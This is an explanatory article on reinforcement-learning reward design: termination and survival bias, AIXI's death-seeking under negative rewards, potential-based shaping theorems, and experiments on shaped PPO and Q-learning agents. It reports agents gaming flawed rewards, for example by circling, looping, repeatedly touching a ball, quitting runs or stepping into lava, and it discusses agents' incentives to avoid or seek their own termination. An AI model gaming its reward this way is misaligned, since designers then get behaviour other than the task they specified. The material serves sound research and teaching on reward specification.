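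Positive rewards can lead an agent to copy an expert's moves but avoid finishing the task. In one example, a task has two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B and then to the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and rewards of about 0.30 for the first move and 0.48 for the second, this scores 0.77. An agent that goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal earns nothing for the step back, but it collects the 0.30 twice and scores 1.06. If those rewards stayed fixed, going back and forth forever would score about 15.

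With a negative reward, the agent has a reason to end the run early even when the expert keeps going. A third formula allows both positive and negative rewards, but it still caused this problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy moves, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learned to end the run instead of imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this effect *termination bias* and the opposite effect *survival bias*.

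These biases can also make a method look better than it is. If the task is to stay upright, an agent whose reward is always positive learns to stay upright even when the discriminator has learned nothing about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues therefore warn that good performance on such tasks is weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

Their remedy is to have the discriminator also learn a reward r for the state after the end, instead of treating that state as worth zero. The end of a run then adds γr/(1 − γ) to the last reward. This is the same ending bonus as before, but its size and sign now come from the expert's behaviour. The formula gives the value directly, but in practice training was much more stable when the agent learned it step by step.

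### An agent that seeks its own death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same effect in AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected return. Nobody can build it because its calculations can't be carried out exactly, but researchers use it to prove what very capable agents would do.

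Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that predicts the agent's next observation, and some of these programs eventually stop producing predictions. No procedure can find and remove them all. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation may add up to less than 1, say 0.97. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions.

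They then prove that, for an agent that maximises expected return, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that always gives a reward of 0. The zero comes from the formula for expected return, not from anyone's choice, because the formula adds up rewards only over futures in which the agent still receives observations.

The two theorems below are about a simpler agent that already knows how its environment works. They assume the agent always has at least one action whose expected return isn't zero.

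- *Theorem 7*: if rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent does not take an action that leads to certain immediate death. Dying is worth 0, and some other action is worth more than 0.
- *Theorem 8*: if rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain immediate death whenever it has one. Dying is worth 0, and everything else is worth less.

Shifting an agent's rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can make it seek death instead of avoiding it.

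The shift matters because it stops when the run ends, like the per-step constant in the first section. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can either earn 0.6 per step forever or end the run.

| | Living | Dying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 6 | 0 | living |
| Subtract 1 per step while alive | −4 | 0 | dying |
| Subtract 1 per step, dead or alive | −4 | −10 | living |

In the middle row, the other rewards are lowered but the value of death stays at 0, which is equivalent to adding a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) = 10 for dying. The last row lowers the value of death too, which restores the gap of 6 between living and dying.

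The same correction works for the delivery robot with the ending bonus of 1. If the designer fines it 1 for every ending, at the moment the bonus would arrive, the fine cancels the bonus and the cost per step has no effect. If the designer fines it only for endings other than a delivery, the robot still gets the bonus for deliveries, which effectively raises their reward from 1 to 1.99. But if deliveries were the only source of reward, this multiplies every policy's return by 1.99 and doesn't change which policy is best. Discounting already made the robot prefer faster deliveries, so in this case the cost per step only gave it a reason to quit.

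Theorem 7 covers only certain death, so it does not establish a general drive for self-preservation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the value of a reward halves with each step. A safe action gives a reward of 1 each time. A dangerous action gives 2, but half the time the run ends before the reward arrives. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If the dangerous action gave more than 3, the agent would choose it every time, although all its rewards are positive and it would almost certainly die within a few steps.

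Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that the missing probability represents death, since they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may just be a bad hypothesis, and they find it equally natural to treat the missing 0.03 as ignorance about what comes next. One cautious rule for deciding under ignorance is to assume the worst reward in the allowed range. With rewards from 0 to 1, the worst is 0, and the agent acts as before. With rewards from −1 to 0, the worst is −1, so the agent no longer gains by seeking death. If the missing probability does mean death, somebody has to decide what a life that ends is worth, and zero is only one possible answer.

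This objection applies more to AIXI than to ordinary agents. A robot with an off switch can end its run, and standard software counts no rewards or penalties after that.

An agent that doesn't know its environment must also estimate which actions would end the run, and its own survival biases the evidence. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that the environment is safe or that every step carries a 50% chance of death. If it survives ten steps, the odds in favour of safety are 1,024 to 1. Even if the environment is dangerous, each step the agent survives makes it more confident of safety, because it can never observe its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

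One tentative suggestion is that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. But such an agent would itself be dangerous, and giving it a safe way to die is a hard design problem.

### Idling: when only action costs

A designer who worries that an agent will quit early may penalize actions but not waiting, which removes the incentive to end the episode. Suppose a robot has no goal worth reaching and an exit two moves away, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. If every step carries a penalty of 0.01, the total penalty is 1 for standing still forever and about 0.02 for walking out, so the robot walks out. If only moves carry the penalty, standing still has none and walking out still totals about 0.02, so the robot stays where it is.

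Whether a cost is small enough to keep the agent working depends on the agent's chance of success. Weitzman gives a simple formula for a box that contains a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise:

z = R − c/p

With R = 1 and c = 0.01, the reservation price is 0.9, only slightly below the reward, if the chance of success is one in ten, and 0 if it is one in a hundred. If the chance is any lower, an agent that gets 0 for doing nothing leaves the box closed, even though the penalty for opening it is only 1% of the reward.

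McCall's unemployed worker faces the same choice. The worker pays only for searching, and staying unemployed has some value, from benefits or leisure. If that value is 0.5 and offers are uniform between 0 and 1, searching is worthwhile only if each offer costs less than 0.125. At a cost of 0.15, searching is worth about 0.45, which is less than 0.5, so the worker doesn't search. At 0.08, it is worth 0.6, so the worker searches and finds an acceptable job after two or three offers on average. McCall uses this to explain "discouraged workers", people who have given up looking because the jobs within their reach don't repay the cost of finding them.

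He notes that the theory also covers a second group, people so rich that no job would tempt them. The two groups behave identically, and a designer likewise can't tell from idleness alone why an agent is idle. The agent may already have achieved its goal, or the cost of acting may exceed the value of anything it could achieve. It may also be a learner that never discovered the reward, in which case idling may not be the best policy.

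An idle agent can start again if its penalty falls, but an agent that has quit cannot, because its run is over. McCall's worker, for example, returns to the market when a lower search cost or new skills that bring better offers make searching worthwhile.

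## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this behaviour. On each lap, the program gained reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

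*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a soccer robot with the same fault. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball because possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay beside the ball and touch it repeatedly.

Both rewards were shaping terms, meant only as hints. Ng and colleagues identified a family of shaping terms that cannot cause this kind of failure, and proved that any shaping term outside the family will cause one in some environment.

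### Why circling pays

Klassen reduces the bicycle's problem to four places in a row, with the goal at the end:

A ⇄ B ⇄ C ⇄ D → goal

Each move between neighbouring places gives a reward of −1, and the move from D to the goal gives 100. There is no discounting. Riding straight from A to the goal returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between A and D.

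| | Task reward only | Bonus of 3 for moving forward | Bonus of 3 forward, charge of 3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back again | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus alone, a rider gains 1 for each round trip between A and B. It can make a thousand round trips, collect 1,000, and still ride to the goal afterwards. No policy is best any more, because another round trip always increases the total reward.

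A designer who tests the bonus only at a lower discount factor can miss the fault. With γ at 0.99, shuttling forever is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the best policy still goes to the goal. With γ at 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and riding straight to the goal about 106, so shuttling is better.

In the last column, the rider loses the same amount of added reward for going back as it gains for going forward. The added rewards cancel, so the round trip returns −2, as it did before the designer added them.

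### The theorem and its proof

To apply the same idea to any task, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Potential works like height on a hill, where a climb and the descent that follows cancel out. The shaping term for a move from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the row above, A, B, C and D have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a term of this form to the rewards does not change the set of best policies.

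The proof consists of adding up the terms. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, the shaping terms contribute

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added once, when the agent arrives, and subtracted once, when it leaves. Both terms carry the same power of γ, so they cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) after T steps.

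If the run ends and the designer has set the potential of terminal states to 0, the first of these two terms is 0. If the run never ends and γ is below 1, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the term vanishes too. Either way,

shaped return = original return − Φ(first state)

The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy loses the same amount. The equation holds for each run, regardless of chance events, so it also holds on average. The ranking of all policies and the gaps between them therefore stay the same, which is more than the theorem requires. A policy that was within 0.1 of the best before shaping is still within 0.1 of it afterwards.

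When there is a discount, a loop can earn a nonzero total from shaping, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Take a state with potential −10, one step from an exit, and let γ be 0.9. A two-step loop that returns to the state earns 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9 in shaping rewards. Leaving at once earns 10. Looping once and then leaving earns 1.9 + 0.81 × 10, which is also 10, and so does looping forever. The loop doesn't increase the total because the 1.9 it earns is offset by the discount on the shaping reward that follows.

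The theorem also implies that a penalty meant to change the best policy cannot work if it has the potential-based form. Suppose a designer wants a cleaning robot to avoid breaking vases and gives every state with a broken vase a potential of −1. Without discounting, the robot loses 1 when it breaks a vase and gets the 1 back when the run ends, so the best policy is the same as before.

### Any other term fails somewhere

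The other half of the theorem is that adding any shaping term not of this form changes the best policy in some environment with some task reward.

A shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged for every possible task reward must be potential-based. The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose two routes lead from the same state to the same end. The first has a task reward of 0 and shaping rewards that total 3, and the second has a task reward of 1 and shaping rewards that total 1. The second route is better at the task, but the agent takes the first because its combined total is 3 rather than 2. To prevent this for every possible task reward, the shaping rewards must have the same total on all routes between the same two states. The designer could then pick one state and define the potential of every other state as the total shaping reward on the way there. The shaping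 reward for each step would equal the difference in potential between the two states it connects.

Other added terms can also leave the best policy unchanged if they are small enough. In the row of four places, a round trip lowers the total reward by 2, so a forward bonus of 1.5 would have left the best policy unchanged even without the penalty for going back, while a bonus of 3 changed it. Similarly, the parcel robot that earned 1 for a ten-step delivery kept delivering at any penalty below 0.1 per step. A designer who knows the environment well enough can calculate how large a term can safely be. Potentials are useful when the designer doesn't know the environment that well.

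Bahrpeyma's current statement of the theorem keeps the qualification that the potential-based form is necessary only if the designer assumes nothing about the environment or its rewards. It also allows the designer to multiply all rewards by a positive number, which does not change how policies rank.

### Conditions that are easy to break

**Terminal states need a potential of zero.** Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits, each one step from the start. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Shaping makes the first exit worth 1,000γ and the second worth 100 + 10γ, leaving out the start's potential, which is subtracted equally from both. The agent therefore prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The leftover term γᵀΦ(last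 state) causes the error, because the agent's choices determine which state comes last.

Grześ had earlier proposed paying no shaping reward on the final move. That only shifts the problem back by one step, since the potential of the state before the exit then has nothing to cancel it. Setting the exit's own potential to zero works, because the final move takes back whatever potential the agent has accumulated. In the row of four places, the move from D to the goal then earns 100 − 9 = 91, and the whole ride returns 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without shaping. (Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9. That adds 9 to every completed ride and does no harm there, but only because there is a single goal and no discount.)

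The rule also covers runs that a designer cuts off. Suppose training stops every run after five steps, the goal is twenty steps away, and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards it. If the potential still counts at the cut-off, a robot gains 15 in added reward by walking towards a goal it cannot reach, and will pass up a nearby reward of 10 to do so. The state where a run stops must therefore have a potential of zero in that run, but it can keep its usual value in runs that pass through it.

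**Potentials must be bounded in endless runs.** They are always bounded on a board with finitely many squares, but not necessarily in an endless corridor. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.05 for each step it spends at the corridor's entrance and nothing elsewhere. Staying at the entrance is worth 0.5 and is the best policy. Now let the potential be 1 at the entrance and grow by a factor of 1/0.9 with each step inwards. Walking inwards forever earns shaping rewards of 0, while staying at the entrance earns −0.1 per step, or −1 in total after discounting. Staying is now worth −0.5 and walking inwards is worth 0, so the best policy has changed to walking inwards.

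**The shaping term needs the agent's own discount factor.** Designers sometimes leave out the γ and add the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is in a state with potential 9, next to a goal with reward 1 and potential 0. Entering the goal earns 1 − 9 = −8 under either term. Under the plain difference, waiting earns 9 − 9 = 0 at every step, so the agent waits forever. Under the correct term, waiting earns 0.99 × 9 − 9 = −0.09 per step, for a discounted total of −9, so entering the goal is better by 1, as it was before shaping.

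The same example shows why tasks without a discount need an extra condition. When γ is 1, the plain difference is the correct term, but the agent still waits. Klassen therefore assumes that every policy in such tasks is certain to end the run eventually.

### A cost per step is not of this form

Potential-based terms add up to the same total for all runs from the same start, while a penalty per step adds up to more over longer runs. So if the agent can influence how long a run lasts, the penalty cannot be potential-based, with or without a discount.

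A per-step cost of c can be written as a change in potential when all runs have the same length. If every run lasts ten steps, for example, the designer can set the potential of each state to c times the number of steps left. Each step then lowers the potential by c, which equals the per-step cost, and the potential reaches zero at the end, as it should.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks that never end. Adding a constant to every reward is then the same as shaping with a constant potential, equal to the added amount divided by γ − 1. For example, a cost of 0.01 per step adds −0.01 to every reward. With γ at 0.99, the potential is −0.01/(−0.01) = 1 in every state, and shaping adds 0.99 × 1 − 1 = −0.01 at each step. The theorem therefore covers a constant per-step cost in an endless run, so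 the cost does not change the best policy.

At a terminal state the potential must be 0 instead of 1, so the last move should earn 0 − 1 = −1. A per-step cost subtracts only 0.01. The difference of 0.99 is the previous section's bonus for ending the run, a reward of 1 that arrives one step later. Müller and Kudenko note that an earlier paper on constant reward shifts left out the condition on terminal states, so its method could change the best policy in tasks that end.

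### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. In principle, the best potential is each state's *optimal value*, the expected return from that state under the best policy. In the row of four places, the optimal values are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these as potentials, each correct move earns 0 in total (from B to C, −1 + 99 − 98) and each move backwards earns −2, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would choose correctly.

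A designer who knew these values would not need a learner, so in practice the potential is an estimate of them. Ng and colleagues based their estimates on distances and subgoals. In one of their grid tasks, a robot receives a reward of −1 per step and moves as intended about 80% of the time. The number of steps it still needs is roughly its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential is minus that number. In another task, the robot has to visit four numbered flags in order and then the goal. If the whole tour takes about 100 steps, the potential starts at −90, rises by 20 at each flag, and is 0 at the goal.

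Potential-based shaping rewards have exactly the same effect as a set of initial estimates, at least for a learner that keeps its estimates in a table. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at zero. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with its estimate for every action in state s at Φ(s). Suppose both ride from B to C for a reward of −1, and the potentials of B and C are 3 and 6. The shaped learner's estimate for the ride is 0 and it receives −1 + 3 = 2, so its error is 2. The other learner's estimate is 3. It receives −1 and reaches a state whose estimated value is 6, for a total of 5, so its error is also 2. Wiewiora proved by induction that the errors always match when the two learners have the same experiences.

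The two learners' estimates still differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates, so the two learners also behave alike. These rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and softmax. For learners that use such rules, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial estimates instead of changing the rewards. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the result to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

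A potential can also depend on the action, which lets a designer give advice such as "prefer turning left here". The offset then differs between actions and no longer cancels when the agent compares them. Suppose turning left is worth 5 and turning right 4, and the potentials are 3 and 0. After shaping, the agent estimates 2 for left and 4 for right. To choose correctly, it has to add the potentials back before comparing.

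### Potentials that change, and more than one agent

Designers often want to revise a potential during training, for instance as the agent's own estimates improve. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if each shaping reward uses the potential in force when the agent left the old state and the one in force when it reached the new state:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent then loses the same amount on leaving a state as it received on arriving. But if the agent receives 5 on arriving at B and the designer lowers B's potential to 3 before the agent moves on, it loses only 3 on leaving and keeps the other 2.

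Learning programs that store and reuse old steps can make this mistake without anyone noticing. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two cases. The cancellation fails if the program updates the potential only for the state where a stored step ends. If the program recomputes the potential for both the start and end states, each update is sound by itself, but the learner is trying to solve a series of different problems. When the potential depends on the agent's own learned estimates, the guarantee is weaker because it applies to a larger process that includes those estimates rather than to the original task.

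Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed turning any advice into a potential that changes over time and depends on the action. They claimed that the best policy would stay the same if all potentials started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, showed that it can still change. From any time t onwards, the shaping terms add up to minus the potential at time t, which by then is no longer zero and differs between actions. The failure did not appear in the original experiments because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction, but with it good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the rewards unchanged and instead biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training, reducing the bias to zero over time.

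Bahrpeyma also describes added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged without being potentials over states. One is a curiosity bonus, which the agent receives for seeing something new. A later deduction must cancel the bonus before the run ends. Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction must be larger than the bonus. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 requires a deduction of 0.2/0.99¹⁰, or about 0.22, ten steps later. The bonuses and deductions then add a discounted total of zero to every run, whatever the agent explored.

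With several agents there may be no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. Game theorists look instead for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, even if every player has a different potential. Shaping lowers each player's return by that player's potential in the starting state, whatever anyone does, so nobody gains a new reason to deviate. The paper also proves, with the same qualification as for one agent, that any other term changes the equilibria of some game.

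The condition on terminal states matters here too. Grześ considers a game of two moves in which two players earn 10 if they coordinate, lose 10 if they fail to, and earn 9 if the first player plays safe. The only equilibria are coordinating and playing safe. If the failed outcome had a potential of 30 and the others 0, failing would earn 20 without discounting, and the players would have a new equilibrium in which they deliberately fail to coordinate.

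### Other changes that leave the best policy alone

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) include potentials in a wider catalogue of reward changes that leave an agent's behaviour the same. They wanted to know how much anyone can learn about a reward function by watching an agent, which depends on what those changes are.

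| Change to the rewards | Where the best policies stay the same | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Add a potential-based term | every environment | the discount factor and the terminal states |
| Multiply all rewards by one positive number | every environment | nothing |
| Shift reward between the possible results of an action, keeping its average | environments with the same transition probabilities | those probabilities |
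| Any change that keeps the best actions best | the environment in question | which actions are best |
| Change the rewards but keep their order, with zero staying at zero | not in general | |

The fourth row includes the three above it. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition. Each state s must have a number Ψ(s) such that the new reward plus γΨ(next state) averages exactly Ψ(s) for every action that was already best, and less than Ψ(s) for every other action. Ψ is then the optimal value under the new rewards. A per-step penalty too small to stop the parcel robot belongs in this row. But to check the condition, the designer has to know which actions are best, which is usually what the agent is supposed to find out.

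As with the scores of outcomes in the first section, keeping rewards in the same order isn't enough to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Two rewards of 1 total more than a single reward of 1.5, but less than that single reward if the designer raises it to 3.

Multiplying all rewards by 2 never changes the best policy, but it can change the behaviour of an agent that favours better actions without always choosing the best. Under the softmax rule, an agent picks an action more often the further its value is above the others. Doubling the rewards doubles these gaps, so the agent picks the best action more often. Adding a potential-based term doesn't change the gaps, so the agent behaves as before.

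The catalogue also connects potentials with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the return of every possible run amounts to potential-based shaping with the same potential at every starting state, except that the rewards for impossible steps can also vary freely. The per-step counterpart of utility theory's harmless constant is therefore a difference of potentials. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines adding a constant at every step as a separate change.

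The third row of the table is the least reliable in practice. If a robot's moves work 80% of the time, adding 0.01 when a move works and −0.04 when it slips changes the average reward by 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.04 = 0, so the best policy stays the same. On a wet floor, where only half the moves work, the average change is −0.015, so the same numbers penalize every move on average. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that if an action's transition probabilities differ between training and use, a reward function that was equivalent to the right one in training can give that action any average reward.

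## What do learning agents settle on when reward terms are added?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because its terms cancel over a whole run. But learning agents adjust their behaviour after single rewards or short sums of rewards. Their software often rescales those rewards first, and they learn only about the places they have visited. Two sets of rewards with the same best policy can therefore train agents to behave differently. Some circle forever, walk into lava or never move, even though the best policy does none of these.

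### A shaping term seen one step at a time

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, split the shaping term into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The term in square brackets measures progress and is zero when the agent stays where it is. The other term depends only on the potential of the state the agent ends up in. Since γ − 1 is negative, this second term rewards the agent for staying where the potential is negative and penalizes it for staying where the potential is positive.

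Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to be −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.99. An agent that turns on the spot at the start receives a shaping reward of 0.01 at every step, which adds up to 3.24 after 324 steps. An agent that walks to the goal in 20 steps receives only about 1.1 from shaping, of which 1 is for progress. These raw totals favor turning on the spot, but the theorem still holds. With discounting, turning on the spot is worth 0.96 and walking to the goal is worth 1.

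Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained their agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that collects a batch of steps, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far each update can change the policy. To judge what counts as better than expected, PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the return from each state. If V is the right estimate without shaping, the right estimate with shaping is V − Φ. The gap between what happened and what the critic expected is then

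r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and shaping drops out at every step. A new critic hasn't yet learned to subtract Φ, however, so early in training the shaping rewards do push the policy around. A critic that sees only part of the map may never learn to subtract it, because Φ depends on where the agent is on the whole map. Software that rescales rewards disturbs the cancellation further.

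In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) chose a training method other than PPO, partly because they expected PPO's multi-step sums to cancel the shaping terms. The cancellation cannot have been complete in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, because their PPO agents learned very differently under different potentials.

### Crossing a wall or a strip of lava

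The agents had to cross a small grid from MiniGrid, a collection of simple navigation tasks. A straight barrier with one gap separates the start from the goal. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and entering the lava ends the run with a reward of 0. The reward for reaching the goal is between 0.1 and 1, and is higher for faster runs. Runs last at most 324 steps, and each has a new map. The agent has no memory and sees only a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares.

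Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared sixteen combinations of task, window and reward. For each combination, they trained ten agents with different random seeds for three million steps each. They registered each experiment's conditions, measures and tests in advance, but they chose one experiment, with a shifted potential, after seeing earlier results. The scores below are average success rates over all of training, so 1 would mean success from the first step.

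| Added reward | Wall, 7 × 7 | Wall, 5 × 5 | Lava, 7 × 7 | Lava, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Potential from shortest path | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Bonus for getting closer, no charge for going back | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

On the lava task, with either window, the shortest-path potential beat both the unshaped reward and the straight-line potential. Its advantage over the unshaped reward is borderline significant for the larger window (p = 0.0499) and clearer for the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on the lava task, and it slowed learning on the wall task with the small window.

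The unshaped agents mostly failed on the lava task because they couldn't find the gap. After the first 100,000 steps or so, they rarely died but often ran out of time, and 88% of those timeouts ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest path leads through the gap, while a straight line to the goal usually points into the lava. The shortest-path potential also comes from a map that the agent never sees, so some of its advantage may come from that extra information. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

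Shaping also led more agents into lava early in training. Because terminal states must have a potential of zero, an agent halfway to the goal, with a potential of −0.5, receives +0.5 for stepping into lava, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole run, dying and reaching the goal bring the same discounted total from shaping, so the best policy still avoids the lava, but an agent early in training has not learned that yet. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger window, 22.5% of unshaped runs ended in lava, compared with 28.9% under the shortest-path potential and 53.3% under the straight-line one. With the smaller window, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Adding a penalty for standing next to lava to the straight-line potential didn't improve the success rate. The gap is in the same line as the lava, so the penalty can also apply to the only way through.

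None of the 20 agents given the bonus for getting closer learned its task. The bonus has the same fault as the bicycle example in the previous section. An agent can step forward, turn round, step back and turn round again in six actions, and each such loop earns up to 0.118. Repeated forever, the loop is worth up to 2.0 after discounting, about as much as a run to the goal. The trained agents looped in nearly every test run.

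### Shifting the potential

With the small window, three of the ten agents trained on the wall task with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. They looped until time ran out, and those runs collected more raw reward (2.51 to 2.77) than runs that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). The hidden reward for staying in place appeared to be the cause.

To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar raised the potential by 1 everywhere except in terminal states, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of the ten new agents still never learned, and the others looped about as often as before. No agent trained without shaping failed on this task, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ through such a small window, or that rescaling the rewards may be the cause, but they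 tested neither idea.

The shift also nearly cancels the reward for reaching the goal, because the agent now loses almost all the potential it has built up on the last step. On these maps the shortest path is 12 squares long, so the agent loses 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92, on the same step that it receives 0.94 for arriving in 20 steps. This leaves a net reward of about 0.02, though the best policy is nearly the same as before.

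In Müller and Kudenko's experiments, a shift did determine whether agents learned. Their agents used Q-learning, like the robot in the corridor of doors. If all estimates of the return start at Q₀, the first try of an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. The agent tends to repeat the action if the reward is above this threshold and tries something else if it is below. A good shaping term should therefore put the rewards for actions that make progress above the threshold and the rewards for all other actions below it.

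Even the ideal potential, the optimal value of each state, can fail if the starting estimates are too high or too low. On a board of 25 × 25 squares, Q-learners with this potential settled on a good route quickly when their estimates started at 0.01, but not within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. High starting estimates make the agent try every action. If the estimates start too low, even a poor move's estimate can rise above those of untried moves, and the agent repeats that move.

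Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by adding a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential. This adds b to the reward of every ordinary step, and b can be chosen to cancel both the starting estimates and any constant cost per step. In their tests that gave a reward only at the goal, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only when b was exactly the calculated value.

With a cost of 1 per step, the results were less reliable, and runs either succeeded quickly or failed completely. At γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of 0, the correction lowers ordinary potentials by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for whatever step ends the run, whether the agent reaches the goal or hits the 250-step limit. Some agents were on an ordinary square when time ran out, learned to value that square, and then kept stepping back into it.

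The reasoning about starting estimates doesn't apply directly to PPO, because PPO doesn't choose actions by comparing such estimates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also chose their shift to reverse the reward for standing still, not to match a starting estimate. The shift's failure is evidence against shifting rewards as a general fix for loops, but it doesn't contradict the Q-learning results.

### The same guarantee on harder tasks

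Juliani and colleagues compared three potentials on 18 simulated robot tasks in which the learner lacked some of its usual sensor readings. They estimated each potential from recordings made by agents with all their sensors. With the unshaped learner's score set to 1.00, two standard ways of estimating a potential averaged 0.85 and 0.96, and their own method, which allows for the missing readings, averaged 1.29. More than half of the gain from their method came from one task, on which the score nearly quadrupled, and its median score was 1.09. All three potentials have the same guarantee about the best policy, but the two standard ones made the learned policies slightly worse on average.

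Jeon, Heim and colleagues found a different benefit in an earlier study, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023). They taught a simulated humanoid robot to run, with the main rewards for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. They then added extra rewards for staying upright, keeping the body 0.60 metres off the ground, and keeping the legs symmetrical. They gave these extra rewards either directly at every step or as changes in a potential, and trained ten agents each way, plus ten without them.

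All three groups learned to run about equally well and equally fast. Final scores varied less from run to run for the agents with potentials, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for those given direct rewards and 2.03 for those given no hints. The agents with potentials also followed the hints less closely. With the direct reward, the robot ran at a height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly as instructed, while with the potential it settled at 0.639. When the researchers varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its normal value, performance held up far better with potentials than with direct rewards. A heavy direct reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

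The theorem does not cover Jeon and colleagues' results. Training was unstable with the correct shaping term, so they dropped γ from it and used the plain difference in potential. As the previous section showed, that version can make waiting next to a goal the best policy. That problem did not arise here, where the agent is rewarded for running at every step and has no goal to wait beside.

### Learning not to move

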